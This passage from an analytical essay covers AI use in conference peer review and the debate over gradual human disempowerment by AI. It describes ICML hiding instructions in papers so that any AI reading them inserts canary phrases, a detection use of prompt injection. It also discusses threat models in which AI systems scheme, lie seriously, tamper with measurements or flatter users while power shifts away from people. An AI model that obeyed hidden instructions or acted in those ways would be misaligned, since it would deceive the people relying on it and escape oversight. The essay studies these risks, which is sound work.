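The first row comes from 1,000 reviews by people whom the organisers had randomly assigned to a policy. For the last row, ICML hid an instruction in each paper for any AI reading it to include two particular phrases in its answer. The organisers picked the phrases from a list of about 170,000 and estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false alarm among roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. But this method catches only reviewers whose AI followed the instruction and who left the phrases in.

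The detector and the survey disagree partly because they measure different things. An AI that explains a paper to a reviewer leaves no trace in the review, while a grammar checker, which even the strict policy allowed, might leave one. Reviewers may also have hidden banned use. Among those under the permissive policy, 36.5 per cent admitted to at least one prohibited use, often because they had too many papers to review or weren't sure what was allowed.

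### How the conferences responded

ICML rejected 497 papers because an author of each had broken its AI ban while reviewing. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports 506 offending reviewers, while Kim, Deng and colleagues report 398. In a statement about its 2026 conference, ICLR (2025) made reviewers responsible for whatever they post. Those whose reviews contained false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. ICLR used detectors to decide which reviews to look at first, then relied on area chairs.

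Both responses hold individuals responsible, as a conference probably must. But a reviewer can take full responsibility for an accurate AI review and still add no judgement of her own. For its 2027 conference, ICLR asks reviewers to first submit an unpolished review written without AI, and treats a substantial mismatch between it and the final version as misrepresentation. If reviewers comply, the conference gets judgements that people formed themselves, and AI affects mainly the wording. This resembles the experiment on metaphors, in which people's ideas stayed varied when AI only polished them.

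### Whether the decisions changed

ICML's experiment is the best evidence on this. Among 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy on reviewers' use of AI, the organisers moved a random tenth to reviewers who weren't allowed to use it. The conference accepted 27.0 per cent of those papers and 26.5 per cent of the rest. Average scores on a scale from 1 to 6 were 3.31 and 3.32. Under the permissive policy, reviews were about 7 per cent longer, which may be why area chairs rated them very slightly higher.

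However, the experiment compared two policies, and reviewers broke both of them. A second comparison covered 940 papers, each with reviewers randomly assigned to the two policies. Reviewers under the permissive policy gave scores 0.002 points higher on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. But the permissive policy lowered the share of human-written reviews by only 12.8 percentage points, as measured by the detector. If the policy affected scores only through the reviews it changed, dividing the interval by 0.128 gives a range for the effect of each changed review. That range extends about half a point in either direction, which could easily decide whether a paper is accepted.

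If we instead use the share of reviewers who said they used AI, which differed by 69 points, the range shrinks to about a tenth of a point. So using AI to help with reading and polishing probably has little effect on the average score, but the effect of having AI write the review is still uncertain. AI could also help some papers and hurt others without changing the acceptance rate, so similar rates don't show that the same papers would get in.

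Observational studies of peer review do find differences associated with AI use. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which ICLR papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one, and 4.9 points more likely if they were borderline. In another study, of 125,000 paper-review pairs, reviews that seemed to involve AI were more lenient toward weak papers. Area chairs' reports that seemed to involve AI also recommended acceptance more often for papers with the same scores. These studies had to infer who used AI, and reviewers who use it may differ from those who don't.

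*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI scores on 8,015 papers that had received both kinds of review. If you pick one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the average human score ranks the accepted one higher about 82 per cent of the time, and the average AI score does so about 71 per cent of the time. This doesn't prove the human reviewers were right, because area chairs may have given AI-sounding reviews less weight. Most reviews were also human, so the human average probably combined more opinions per paper.

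### What the research community has lost, kept and gained

Some of the gains from using AI in peer review are substantial. Of the ICML reviewers who used AI, 76 per cent said that it saved them time, and about as many said that it improved their reviews. Human reviewers also miss errors. In one earlier experiment, only one of 79 human reviews caught a planted error. ICLR (2026) reports that 35.4 per cent of ICML authors with theoretical results who answered a survey said Google's paper-checking tool had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. Authors get this feedback privately before they submit, so it does not replace reviewers' judgement.

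AI reviews may even be better than human ones. King and Worthington (2026) found in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they tried. Li (2026) objects in *Is AI review better than human review?* that one of the judges was an AI and that the former editors who also judged hadn't read the papers closely. When the AAAI conference added one labelled AI review to each of nearly 23,000 papers, survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, but also found them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. AI is clearly useful as a source of comments for authors.

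Even a good AI review doesn't replace everything that human reviewers supplied, and the clearest loss so far is variety. Baumann and colleagues had AI agents review 60 ICLR papers and measured how similar the reviews of each paper were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Human reviews averaged 0.81 and AI reviews 0.88. The agents also asked the same questions about unrelated papers. One stock phrase appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7 per cent of papers, while no phrase appeared in human reviews of as many as 1 per cent. The difference was much smaller among the reviews that people submitted to ICLR, perhaps because reviewers used various models and prompts, or because some reviews in the "human" group also had AI help.

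Reviewers' own accounts suggest that they kept much of their knowledge of the papers. Of those who used AI, 84 per cent said they checked its output very or extremely carefully. But 15 per cent of reviewers under the permissive policy used AI to find a paper's strengths or weaknesses, and 16 per cent used it to draft an outline or part of the review, although the policy prohibited both. Nearly half of the area chairs surveyed also used AI, often to combine the reviewers' opinions. An author can therefore receive a decision in which one AI wrote a review, another summarised it, and a person approved each step, much as in the freight yard consultation.

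Conferences can't yet run without unpaid reviewers, so reviewers still seem able to make conferences meet their demands by refusing to work. ICML needs reviewers enough to require many of its authors to review. If conferences came to rely on AI-drafted reviews, a refusal would disrupt them less, even if every remaining reviewer read every draft carefully.

The evidence on training is the thinnest. Some ICML respondents said that learning about a subfield, or how to write a better review, was an important reason to review, and 37 per cent of respondents were doctoral students. Among reviewers who used AI, 38 per cent said they felt more engaged and only 9 per cent less, which is some evidence against the worry that they learn less. But nobody has followed these students to see whether they can judge a paper on their own a few years later.

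### Work that employers can't see

Outside research, it is harder to measure how much work people have handed to AI, partly because they hide it. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 48,340 people by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. Roughly half of the employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules. Over half said they had concealed their use of AI and presented its output as their own.

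The survey relies on people's own accounts and doesn't show how much of their work AI did. Still, many employers probably don't know how much they depend on their staff's own thinking. An employer who assumes a report took an analyst a week will treat the analyst as hard to replace. Hiding her use of AI may protect her bargaining position for a while, even as she learns less from writing each report. If her employer later finds out that an AI wrote most of them, she could lose the influence she had seemed to keep.

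### From changed work to lost influence

The figures on reviews and offices show that AI does more of the writing and some of the judging, but not that reviewers or employees have less influence over their institutions as a result. Evidence of that would be, for example, a finding that conference organisers paid less attention to reviewers' demands as AI reviews became common. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts such losses across whole societies, which goes well beyond anything researchers have measured.

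Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this step, arguing that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers while their influence disappears. Historically, people have interpreted new technology, organised and fought back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America demanded protective rules on AI. Institutions also differ, so the European Union, China and the United States may take quite separate paths. Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause a *social singularity*, a social upheaval large enough to redirect the technology before it arrives.

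His criticism is partly unfair. *Gradual Disempowerment* does discuss strikes, regulation and revolt, and explains that they might fail because, for example, AI could replace strikers or help a state put down protests. But he is right that the paper gives little attention to how people would react as disempowerment progressed, and peer review offers some support for his view. Within about a year of the ICLR figures, conferences had tried bans, traps, a randomised experiment and a new kind of review form. The results were mixed. About half of the reviews under ICML's ban still showed signs of AI, and several respondents thought reviewers could already get around the trap.

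The two positions are easier to reconcile if we consider when people resist. Screenwriters could press for rules on AI in 2023 because studios still needed them to write. A strike by people who only approve AI scripts would worry a studio less, unless the law or a contract required their approval. Competition may also push institutions to delegate before anyone organises against it. Jedlička allows that disempowerment could proceed for a long time, much as the gradual scenarios describe, before unrest interrupts it, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades.

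## Why users keep approving what few of them would choose together

Strikes and revolts need many people to act at once. A user who dislikes where delegation is heading could stop delegating on her own, but she would give up something useful and change almost nothing.

### Twenty minutes saved, thirty minutes lost

Suppose a million people write to the same public agency about taxes and benefits. Each can save 20 minutes by having an assistant write her letter. But the assistant's letters are long, and staff need more time to find the question in them, so each letter adds a total of 30 minutes to the time callers spend on hold. Spread evenly over a million people, that is about 0.002 seconds each.

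Nobody would notice 0.002 seconds, so each person is right to approve her letter. But if everyone approves, each person saves 20 minutes and then spends an extra 30 on hold, a net loss of 10 minutes. Anyone who realizes this and goes back to writing her own letter loses 30 minutes instead of 10, because she gives up the 20 minutes saved and still spends the extra time on hold.

Let b be the time a delegation saves the person who approves it, c the total time it costs everyone, and N the number of people. She bears only c/N of the cost herself, so delegating pays for her whenever b is greater than c/N. If everyone does it, they all lose when c is greater than b. There is a trap when both are true:

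c/N < b < c.

An *external cost* is a cost of a choice that falls on people who did not make the choice. In a group this large, nearly all of c is external, so there is a trap only if the external cost of a delegation exceeds the private gain.

If each letter added only 5 minutes to other people's waiting, everyone would end up 15 minutes better off. Delegation would then be a net benefit, however many people approved it. It could even shorten other people's waiting, if the assistant wrote more clearly than most people do and staff got through its letters faster. A million approvals could occur in any of these cases, so you can't tell from the approvals alone whether there is a trap.

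A trap is also hard to see early on. If half the people delegate, everyone loses 15 minutes on hold. Those who delegate are still 5 minutes ahead of where they started, and the rest are 15 minutes behind. Users stay ahead until two-thirds of people delegate, so a survey before then would find them satisfied.

People can lose influence as well as time when an institution no longer needs their work. Each delegation may take away a tiny part of that influence, which is much harder to compare with 20 minutes saved than lost time is.

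### The railway nobody voted to close

In *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), the Cornell economist Alfred Kahn described how small choices can settle a large question. His example, recounted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), was a passenger rail line that served Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s. It was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The line earned too little to continue, and the railway closed it in May 1959, to the dismay of commuters.

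Each traveller had only decided how to make one trip, while the railway had to decide whether to run trains at all. Kahn argued that when a hundred consumers each make a small choice and the market responds with a large change, they would not necessarily have voted for that change. They can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose. Someone who drove on a dry day made it slightly less likely that there would be a train when it snowed, even though she assumed there would be one.

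As a test, Kahn proposed asking each resident how much she would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the line open. Suppose the line costs $300,000 a year, and 10,000 residents each spend $20 on tickets but would pledge $50. The line takes in $200,000 and closes, although residents value it at $500,000. Kahn believed that the actual residents would have pledged more than they spent, but his evidence was introspection. If the residents in the example would pledge only $25 each, they value the line at $250,000, which is less than it costs, and the railway is right to close it.

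Approving a single step is like choosing how to make today's trip, while deciding whether a function should pass to AI is like deciding whether to run trains. A planning officer who approves a drafted decision may assume that colleagues who can write one unaided will be there when a draft is bad. But every good draft she approves makes it a little harder for the council to justify those colleagues' salaries. She could approve drafts every day for a year and still oppose handing the function to AI, without contradicting herself.

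A user might also approve both the individual choices and their combined result. Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, a teaching summary of Kahn's article, asks what people would have said 75 years earlier if offered fast private vehicles that would also bring 40,000 deaths a year, global warming and endless commuting. Some would surely have refused, but many might have accepted because people value being able to travel so much. Nobody asked them, so we don't know what they would have chosen.

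### What students would pay to quit together

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,000 American college students made choices about giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students who named a price for quitting might later get a random offer of real money, which they would receive only if their answers implied that they would accept it.

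The table gives the average answers.

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| One user quits and her peers carry on | She needs $55 | She needs $47 |
| One user quits, and the researchers ask the other participants at her university to quit too | She needs $39 | She needs $37 |
| All participants at her university quit, valued by users | She would pay $24 | She would pay $6 |
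| All participants at her university quit, valued by users and non-users together | They would pay $43 each | They would pay $9 each |

Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that TikTok makes its users better off. The letter writers fit the same pattern. Once everyone delegates, each would need 20 minutes in return for stopping alone, but would give up to 10 minutes to have everyone stop.

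The researchers also asked people why they kept using a platform they wanted switched off for themselves and their network. Fear of missing out was the most common main reason, at 40 per cent for TikTok and 76 per cent for Instagram. Only 5 per cent said they would prefer a world without Maps, an app with no social side, compared with 57 per cent for TikTok and 58 per cent for Instagram. So the students weren't just wishing for fewer apps, and an app can be popular without most people wishing it didn't exist.

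Whether most users are in a trap depends on how you ask. By the money measure, 60 per cent of TikTok users would rather have it gone from their campus, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46 and 57 per cent. Bursztyn and colleagues also acknowledge that college students aren't typical of everyone. For many tasks, an AI assistant is more like Maps than TikTok because it is useful even if nobody else has one. A similar trap seems more likely where people's results depend on how they compare with others.

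When people leave a product together, their alternatives may also improve. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared a single user leaving TikTok with a proposed American ban that would make everyone leave at once. People valued other social apps much more if everyone left. Similarly, a reviewer who gives up AI on her own still has just as many papers to read, but if all reviewers gave it up, conferences might have to assign each of them fewer.

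### When other people's consent weakens a refusal

In the letter example, a refusal always saves other people the same 30 minutes. But refusing can do little to protect a person's privacy if other people consent.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a platform with two users whose data are so closely related that one person's reveal almost everything about the other's. Information about each user is worth 1 to the platform. The first user values her privacy at one half, so she sells. The second values hers at 3 and would never have sold first, but the platform can already infer nearly everything about her, so she will sell for almost nothing. Her data in turn reveal the first user's, so the first user can't charge much either, and the platform gets both users' data at a price close to zero.

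Both users consented, but the result is bad overall because the platform gains 2 from learning everything while the users lose 3.5 between them. If the second user had valued her privacy at only 0.8, their combined loss would have been 1.3, and the sharing would have been worthwhile in total, even though the platform kept nearly all of the benefit. So this trap also exists only if the harm exceeds the gain.

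The example also suggests that what people agree to may be a poor guide to what they value. The second user sells something she values at 3 for almost nothing, so an observer could easily conclude that she doesn't care about privacy. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, people have made that argument about real users, who give their data away for little or no direct benefit. Similarly, users who approve most of an AI's work may be happy with the arrangement, or they may see little point in being the only one to refuse.

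In a related model from *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020), a company that collects data has to pay each person only for the harm that her own disclosure does to her, not for its effect on anyone else. The problem gets worse as the number of people grows, because each contribution matters less and the gap between what the data are worth to society and what the company pays for them widens. But sharing can also help other people, as when drivers reveal their location and others can avoid the traffic.

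Choosing a different company may not help. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, competition between platforms doesn't correct the low prices or the excessive sharing, and it can leave people worse off. Both papers are theoretical, so they show how consent can fail in this way but not how often it does.

### Falling behind

Competition penalises people who keep doing the work themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that firms that insist on close human oversight will lose out to firms that let AI make more decisions. Training a human expert takes years, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing and run it all night. Employers also pay taxes on wages and must follow rules on minimum pay and safety, and few equivalent costs apply to AI. The paper doesn't measure this effect. The argument also depends on AI doing the work well, since a firm that delegates badly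 can lose its customers.

Suppose two planning consultancies split a market equally. One starts using AI to write its reports, cuts its fees and takes most of the clients, so the other does the same to survive. They end up with equal shares again, but at lower fees. The clients have gained what the firms lost, so this isn't yet a trap for society. It could become one if both firms have also stopped training junior staff and a town later needs people who can tell when a report is wrong.

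The pressure can be just as strong inside a firm. If a consultant writes two reports a week and her colleague approves five that an AI wrote, a manager who counts reports will think she is slow. Nobody forces her to delegate, and she has full control over each report she writes, but she may lose her job if she keeps writing them herself.

The closest experimental evidence is about schoolwork. In the two main experiments in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child, worth $60, depending on how many other teenagers in their area used AI. They knew that their answers could determine whether they received the subscription or money. Parents would pay about $11 more, an increase of more than 60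 per cent, when 80 per cent of other teenagers used AI than when 20 per cent did.

In one of the experiments, the researchers told about half of 993 American parents that students who had used AI without restrictions later scored nearly 20 per cent lower on quantitative reasoning when tested without it. On average, the warned parents then expected AI to harm such skills, while the others still expected it to help. The warned parents would pay just as much for the subscription, but 57 per cent of them would prefer a world where no student could use AI, compared with 44 per cent of the others.

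In follow-up experiments, information about other teenagers' use had little effect on how parents rated the product's quality, which suggests that popularity did not persuade them the product was good. Many parents who supported a ban said they would still let their child use AI for fear that the child would fall behind.

The gap between what these parents bought and what they wanted may have other causes. A parent may think that three months won't do much harm, or that her own child will use AI sensibly and other people's children won't. She also gave up nothing by saying that she would prefer a world without AI in schools. Still, the experiment suggests that telling users about a collective harm may change what they would vote for without changing what they approve.

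### Why going back costs more than staying out

People could let AI take over a task, then take it back if they don't like the result. Taking it back is much easier if they can still do the task themselves.

Suppose the letter writers get out of practice, and writing a letter unaided now takes them 35 minutes instead of 20. Each still loses 30 minutes on hold if everyone keeps delegating, but would spend 35 minutes writing if everyone stopped. By the condition above, there is no longer a trap, because delegating a letter now saves 35 minutes and adds 30 to the time on hold. But the trap has disappeared only because writing unaided got slower, and everyone is worse off than before, when a letter took 20 minutes and added nothing to the time on hold.

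They could recover their old speed by practising. If that took ten letters, each still taking 35 minutes, they would lose 50 minutes in total. They would then gain 10 minutes per letter and break even on the fifteenth. This is worth doing for people who write a lot of letters, but everyone has to get through the first ten together.

The warning about lost skills came from a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Students who had practised with unrestricted AI scored 17 per cent lower on maths tests after they lost access to it. But Bursztyn and colleagues report that a version which guided students through problems without giving them the solutions did little or no harm to later learning. Experienced professionals may also keep their skills better than teenagers who are still learning them.

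Institutions can decline in the same way. Living Economics describes how railways lost passengers to cars and planes, then found it harder to attract investment and competent managers, so the service deteriorated and driving made even more sense. People might keep driving on congested roads as long as the trains got worse faster than the traffic did. Similarly, a planning office that had shrunk from twenty officials to two would have trouble rebuilding, because it would need to recruit eighteen people and the officials best placed to train them would have left.

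Other people also come to depend on the faster service. Once builders schedule their work around quicker planning decisions, they would see a return to the old waiting time as a failure, even though they used to plan around it.

### People can vote for limits

The obvious reply is that people can vote for a rule instead of relying on millions of separate refusals. In the original letter example, everyone gains 10 minutes if all stop, so a rule against AI letters should pass unanimously, even if every voter currently uses an assistant. Many governments solved a similar problem by banning leaded petrol, which drivers had willingly bought for decades.

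This is a strong reply, and it works wherever someone puts the right question to people who can enforce the answer. If a town votes to let AI handle loft conversions, and keeps the staff and the legal power to reverse the decision, it has exercised collective control, even if the decision turns out badly.

But somebody has to notice the problem and put it on the ballot. Voters can notice longer waits on the phone without knowing that assistants caused them. *Living Economics* points out that only governments can offer voters the large decisions that markets break into small ones, but governments often fail to do so because they lack foresight or are influenced by special interests. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that companies that profit from replacing people will have the money and a motive to shape policy.

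A majority may also gain from an arrangement that is bad overall. Suppose AI saves 600,000 of the letter writers 35 minutes each and the other 400,000 only 5 minutes each, while each letter still takes up 30 minutes of people's time in total. Everyone delegates. The majority end up 5 minutes ahead and vote to carry on, while the minority end up 25 minutes behind. The average person loses 7 minutes. A ban wouldn't be the best answer here either, because only the letters that save 5 minutes take up more time than they save.

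A vote also binds only the people in its jurisdiction. A town can set rules for its own planning office, but not for consultancies that compete across the country, and a country has the same problem with firms abroad. An assistant that declined such work on its own initiative would have even less reach, since its users could switch to another assistant.

The timing of the vote also matters. If people vote before they get out of practice, a rule against AI letters immediately makes everyone 10 minutes better off. If they vote after a letter takes them 35 minutes to write unaided, the same rule leaves each of them 5 minutes worse off per letter until they relearn the skill.

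## The case that people who control their own AI also control society

People who each control their own AI might also control their society by voting, shopping, investing, organising and arguing with better help than anyone has had before. Several economists and AI researchers think this would keep people, or at least some people, in charge. Many of them are replying to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that once institutions no longer need human work, they may stop serving people.

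### Better shoppers and better voters

Markets and elections already turn millions of separate choices into a collective result. If enough customers switch to a different bakery, the old one improves or closes, even if none of them meant to steer the economy. AI assistants that read the small print and compare every supplier should make it harder to profit from customers' ignorance. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson suggests that many problems of oversight could disappear if everyone had an AI that represented their political interests.

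Small improvements can add up just as small biases do. If 101 people vote independently and each is right 52 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 66 per cent of the time. If assistants raise each voter's accuracy to 60 per cent, the majority is right 98 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example.

Much of this gain can disappear if everyone follows the same adviser, so the argument is strong for assistants that help people use what they already know but weaker for those that supply the answer.

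Markets have a different weakness. They respond to people who have money and to costs that buyers bear, so a perfectly informed user still has reason to approve a delegation that costs other people more than it saves the user.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that humans have much control to lose, and asks when they ever had it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and answers Cowen's response to the paper. Cowen points out that one person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against her, but that societies hardly ever unite like this. He expects AIs to be no better at uniting, since American and Chinese systems are unlikely to conspire with each other, so he thinks checks and balances will probably last.

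Mowshowitz replies that the paper doesn't assume collusion. People, firms and governments will supervise their AIs less and less, even if everyone has a capable AI that obeys only its user, because those who insist on checking will fall behind. He grants that no single entity was ever in control. But institutions needed people, so the ones that failed people badly enough eventually broke down.

Cowen gives a good reason to doubt that one bloc of AIs will rule everybody. But even if rival AIs keep one another in check, that wouldn't protect people who have nothing to bargain with.

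### Who keeps what an AI earns

So it matters whether people would still have money if AI did nearly all the work. Davidson accepts that wages would disappear, but expects people to keep owning companies, land and computers, and to have AIs invest for them. Even if AIs earned wages, competition from cheap copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

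Mowshowitz expects many AIs to have no owner in practice, because people will choose to set them free. Davidson sees no competitive reason to do so, since an owner can let an AI run her business unsupervised and still keep the profits. He seems right, since owning what it earns wouldn't make an AI work faster.

If some AIs did own property, however, their share of wealth could grow if they saved more than people. One reply to Davidson is that AIs might earn more than they cost to run and invest the difference. Suppose people and unowned AIs each start with half of all wealth and earn a 10 per cent return. The AIs reinvest all of it, while people spend 3 points and reinvest 7. After 50 years, people are nearly 30 times richer, but their share of all wealth has fallen from a half to about a fifth. The example depends on AIs starting with half the wealth, which Davidson doubts would happen.

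Jan Kulveit, one of the paper's lead authors, objects that ownership and taxation both depend on the state, so people who live on investments or government payments instead of wages rely more on the government, while it needs them less. Davidson asks why they would rely on it more, since property already depends entirely on the state. David Duvenaud, a co-author, answers that someone who loses her savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension might.

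Duvenaud also points out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. This example is now out of date, because Anthropic went public in November 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Besides, a rule that keeps most people out of an investment probably keeps most AIs out too, and mainly benefits the people who are allowed in.

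Davidson's argument that people as a whole would not run out of money is more convincing than the case against it. But he expects only a small fraction of people to own much of the capital, so everyone else could still run out.

### A few dozen people at the top

Davidson's main claim is that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among some people. He finds it hard to see how the people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose their own power, since there may be only a few dozen of them and they could ask a truthful AI where things were heading. He thinks everyone could lose power even with alignment solved, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He wrote these notes after a couple of days with the paper and calls them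 very rough.

He also expects so small a group to cooperate, because its members would face the same choice repeatedly. For example, suppose two AI companies each earn 3 a year if both keep people in charge. A company that secretly stops doing so earns 5 a year until the other finds out, and after that both earn 1. If each company values next year's earnings at 90 per cent of this year's, cheating is worse than cooperating only if the other company notices within six years.

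So a few companies that can inspect one another may well hold to an agreement. But inspection may be difficult. In an objection to his own argument, Davidson describes one country's AI needing to see the training data and code of another's to check that it will keep a commitment, and the other country refusing for fear of giving away secrets. The calculation also assumes that the game continues. If one year's cheating gave a company a permanent lead, the threat of later punishment would do little to deter it.

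David Krueger, another co-author, gives different reasons to expect that leaders will fail to keep control. They may accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then does as it pleases. The more people who accept, the harder it is for others to refuse, because they need power now to have any later. Even when everyone would gain from cooperating, there may be no obviously correct way to divide the gains. Davidson objects that a leader with a properly aligned AI could hand power to an AI that represents her interests. Krueger's reasons show that leaders could knowingly give up power, but not that most would.

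Krueger also says that Davidson treats the economy too much in isolation, when losses of human control in the economy, culture and politics can reinforce one another. Davidson wonders why human control in each area wouldn't instead strengthen it in the others, given that people start out in a strong position.

Suppose that for each point of influence people lose in the economy, they lose half a point in politics the next year, and vice versa. An initial loss of 10 points then leads to further losses of 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total approaches 20 points. If each point lost instead led to a further loss of 1.1 points, the losses would grow every year. Connections between systems therefore make any loss worse, but people lose everything only if the connections are strong enough, and nobody has measured how strong they are.

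### Kings who kept their titles

Davidson assumes that people who formally control a state will keep controlling it, but Kulveit thinks that the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they control it. If a government's AI is aligned with the state in general, officials approve what it does without having much real power. If the AI is instead aligned with one person, such as the president, a republic turns into a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

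This is a difficulty for anyone who says "the government's AI will be aligned" without saying with whom. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned with the state wouldn't protect the state's people, as the state is supposed to do. The answers probably depend on who can change the AI's instructions. A government could require a minister, a court and a parliament to agree to any change, much as it already divides other powers.

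Kulveit cites the British monarchy as evidence that formal power can become empty. Kings once had a large say in what taxes to collect and how to spend them. The tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king now has almost no say in either.

Another commenter replies that kings lost their power through violence or the threat of it. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded. Parliament's supporters later overthrew James II, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British monarchs gave up their remaining powers knowing what could happen if they refused. On this reading, the example looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. The commenter concedes that persuasion also mattered, since aristocrats read witty commoners such as Voltaire and some came to agree with them.

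The example of the kings shows that a ruler can keep a title after losing the power behind it, which supports Kulveit's argument against the claim that formal control is enough. But the kings lost their power to other people, so the example also fits Davidson's view that some people lose power to others more easily than humanity as a whole loses it.

### Three conditions that might protect people

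Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, made a more specific case in an online comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*. He named three conditions that he expects to hold and that would make much of the paper's story unlikely.

- *Baseline alignment*: developers can easily prevent AIs from telling serious lies or tampering with measurements, if they want to.
- *No strong AI rights*: no powerful society gives highly productive AIs rights like those of humans, especially property rights, until it is fairly confident that they share human values.
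- *No hot global war*: people don't find themselves in a conflict so desperate that risking humanity's destruction looks reasonable.

If these conditions hold, owners will know what their AIs are doing, politicians will be able to change systems with obviously bad results, and people will still choose what to read and watch. Roger asks what would stop a politician from winning votes by pointing out that everyone was starving while the state built gold statues for AI gods.

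Roger isn't certain that the first condition will hold. He guesses there is a 20 per cent chance that AIs able to replace people will scheme against them, and a 10 per cent chance that AIs will lie in serious ways even if they don't scheme. If the 10 per cent applies to the cases without scheming, the condition has about a 28 per cent chance of failing. He agrees with the paper that any of the three conditions would be hard to restore once lost.

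One of the paper's co-authors replied that he mostly agreed about the conditions but could imagine serious disempowerment without any of them failing completely. Ruthless companies do a lot of harm without lying outright. AIs might lack legal rights and still make most decisions, because people who let them would outcompete those who didn't. He also doubted that owners know what their property is doing, since he had little idea what the companies he held shares in were doing.

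His main point was that competition as a whole can cause harm even when no single act is obviously bad. A chief executive can close a harmful department, but that changes little if every company does the same harmful thing to stay competitive. Politicians can also know about a bad result and leave it alone because of their incentives.

Roger answered that companies mostly serve their shareholders today, so he would expect AI-run companies to make their owners rich. He asked for a simple, plausible story in which power ends up with AIs rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

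Davidson comes closest to telling such a story. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others that adapt their models. People who hand over more to AI do better than their rivals, and come to believe that doing so is right. They prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the long-term risks, so the few who want warnings lose influence. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubts that culture would change so much, partly because he expects the older generation to stay alive.

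Roger's conditions would protect people well against theft and deception. They would protect them less well against a trap, since users' individual approvals can add up to harm even when users own everything and nobody lies to them. But many people would notice and oppose mass starvation, so the co-author's reply works better for losses that are small or hard to trace.

### An assistant that works like a limb

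Some researchers think the right kind of AI would increase people's power by its nature. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay argues that *corrigibility* would solve gradual disempowerment. A corrigible AI, in his sense, behaves like a part of its user and has no separate aims. He says using one is more like getting prosthetic legs than being carried in a sedan chair.

People who stay in charge of their AI may lose to people who don't. Ryan Greenblatt, another sceptic of the paper, tested this with an imagined race between two companies. Company A wants AI descended from its own to win, and doesn't care whether people control it. Company B wants its people to stay in control. B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead.

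If alignment is solved, B's AI can compete as hard as A's and let people decide what to do with what it wins. B then wins almost half the time. If alignment isn't solved, B spends a month on safety work that succeeds half the time. B now needs a lead of more than a month, which it has a third of the time, so its chance of winning with people in control is one in six. Keeping people in charge therefore barely reduces B's chance of winning if alignment is solved, but otherwise cuts it by two-thirds. The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases explains why people who expect alignment to be easy worry much less about competition.

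Responding to the corrigibility argument, one of the paper's co-authors said that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might not solve problems that people can only solve together. He wasn't sure, and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter. In an arms race, wise AI diplomats might negotiate a truce, but they might also invent cleverer threats, or refuse a complicated deal because it could leave them with less power later.

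He compares people to monkeys who have loyal human advocates in a city where businesses and the government want the monkeys' forest. The advocates argue well, but the businesses and the government keep outbidding them for land. The analogy is a little unfair, since people would start out owning much of the city. As Davidson says of a similar comparison, none of the human economy is geared towards providing goods for monkeys.

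### What a warning can do

Greenblatt also argues that people would ask their AI what a planned arrangement would do to them, and choose something else if the answer was bad. This seems right when a person can do that alone, but it works less well when the result depends on what everyone does.

The letter writers each save 20 minutes by delegating and then lose 30 on hold. Even if every assistant explained this trap perfectly, delegating would still save each user 20 minutes, so the warning wouldn't change which choice is better for her. Likewise, warning parents that AI might harm teenagers' skills didn't reduce what the parents would pay for a subscription.

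Assistants could go further and help users make a joint pledge. If more than two-thirds of people stop delegating, even those who stop are better off than if everyone delegated. But if 70 per cent stop, each of them gains only 1 minute, while each person who keeps delegating gains 21. So people have a reason to leave the signing to others.

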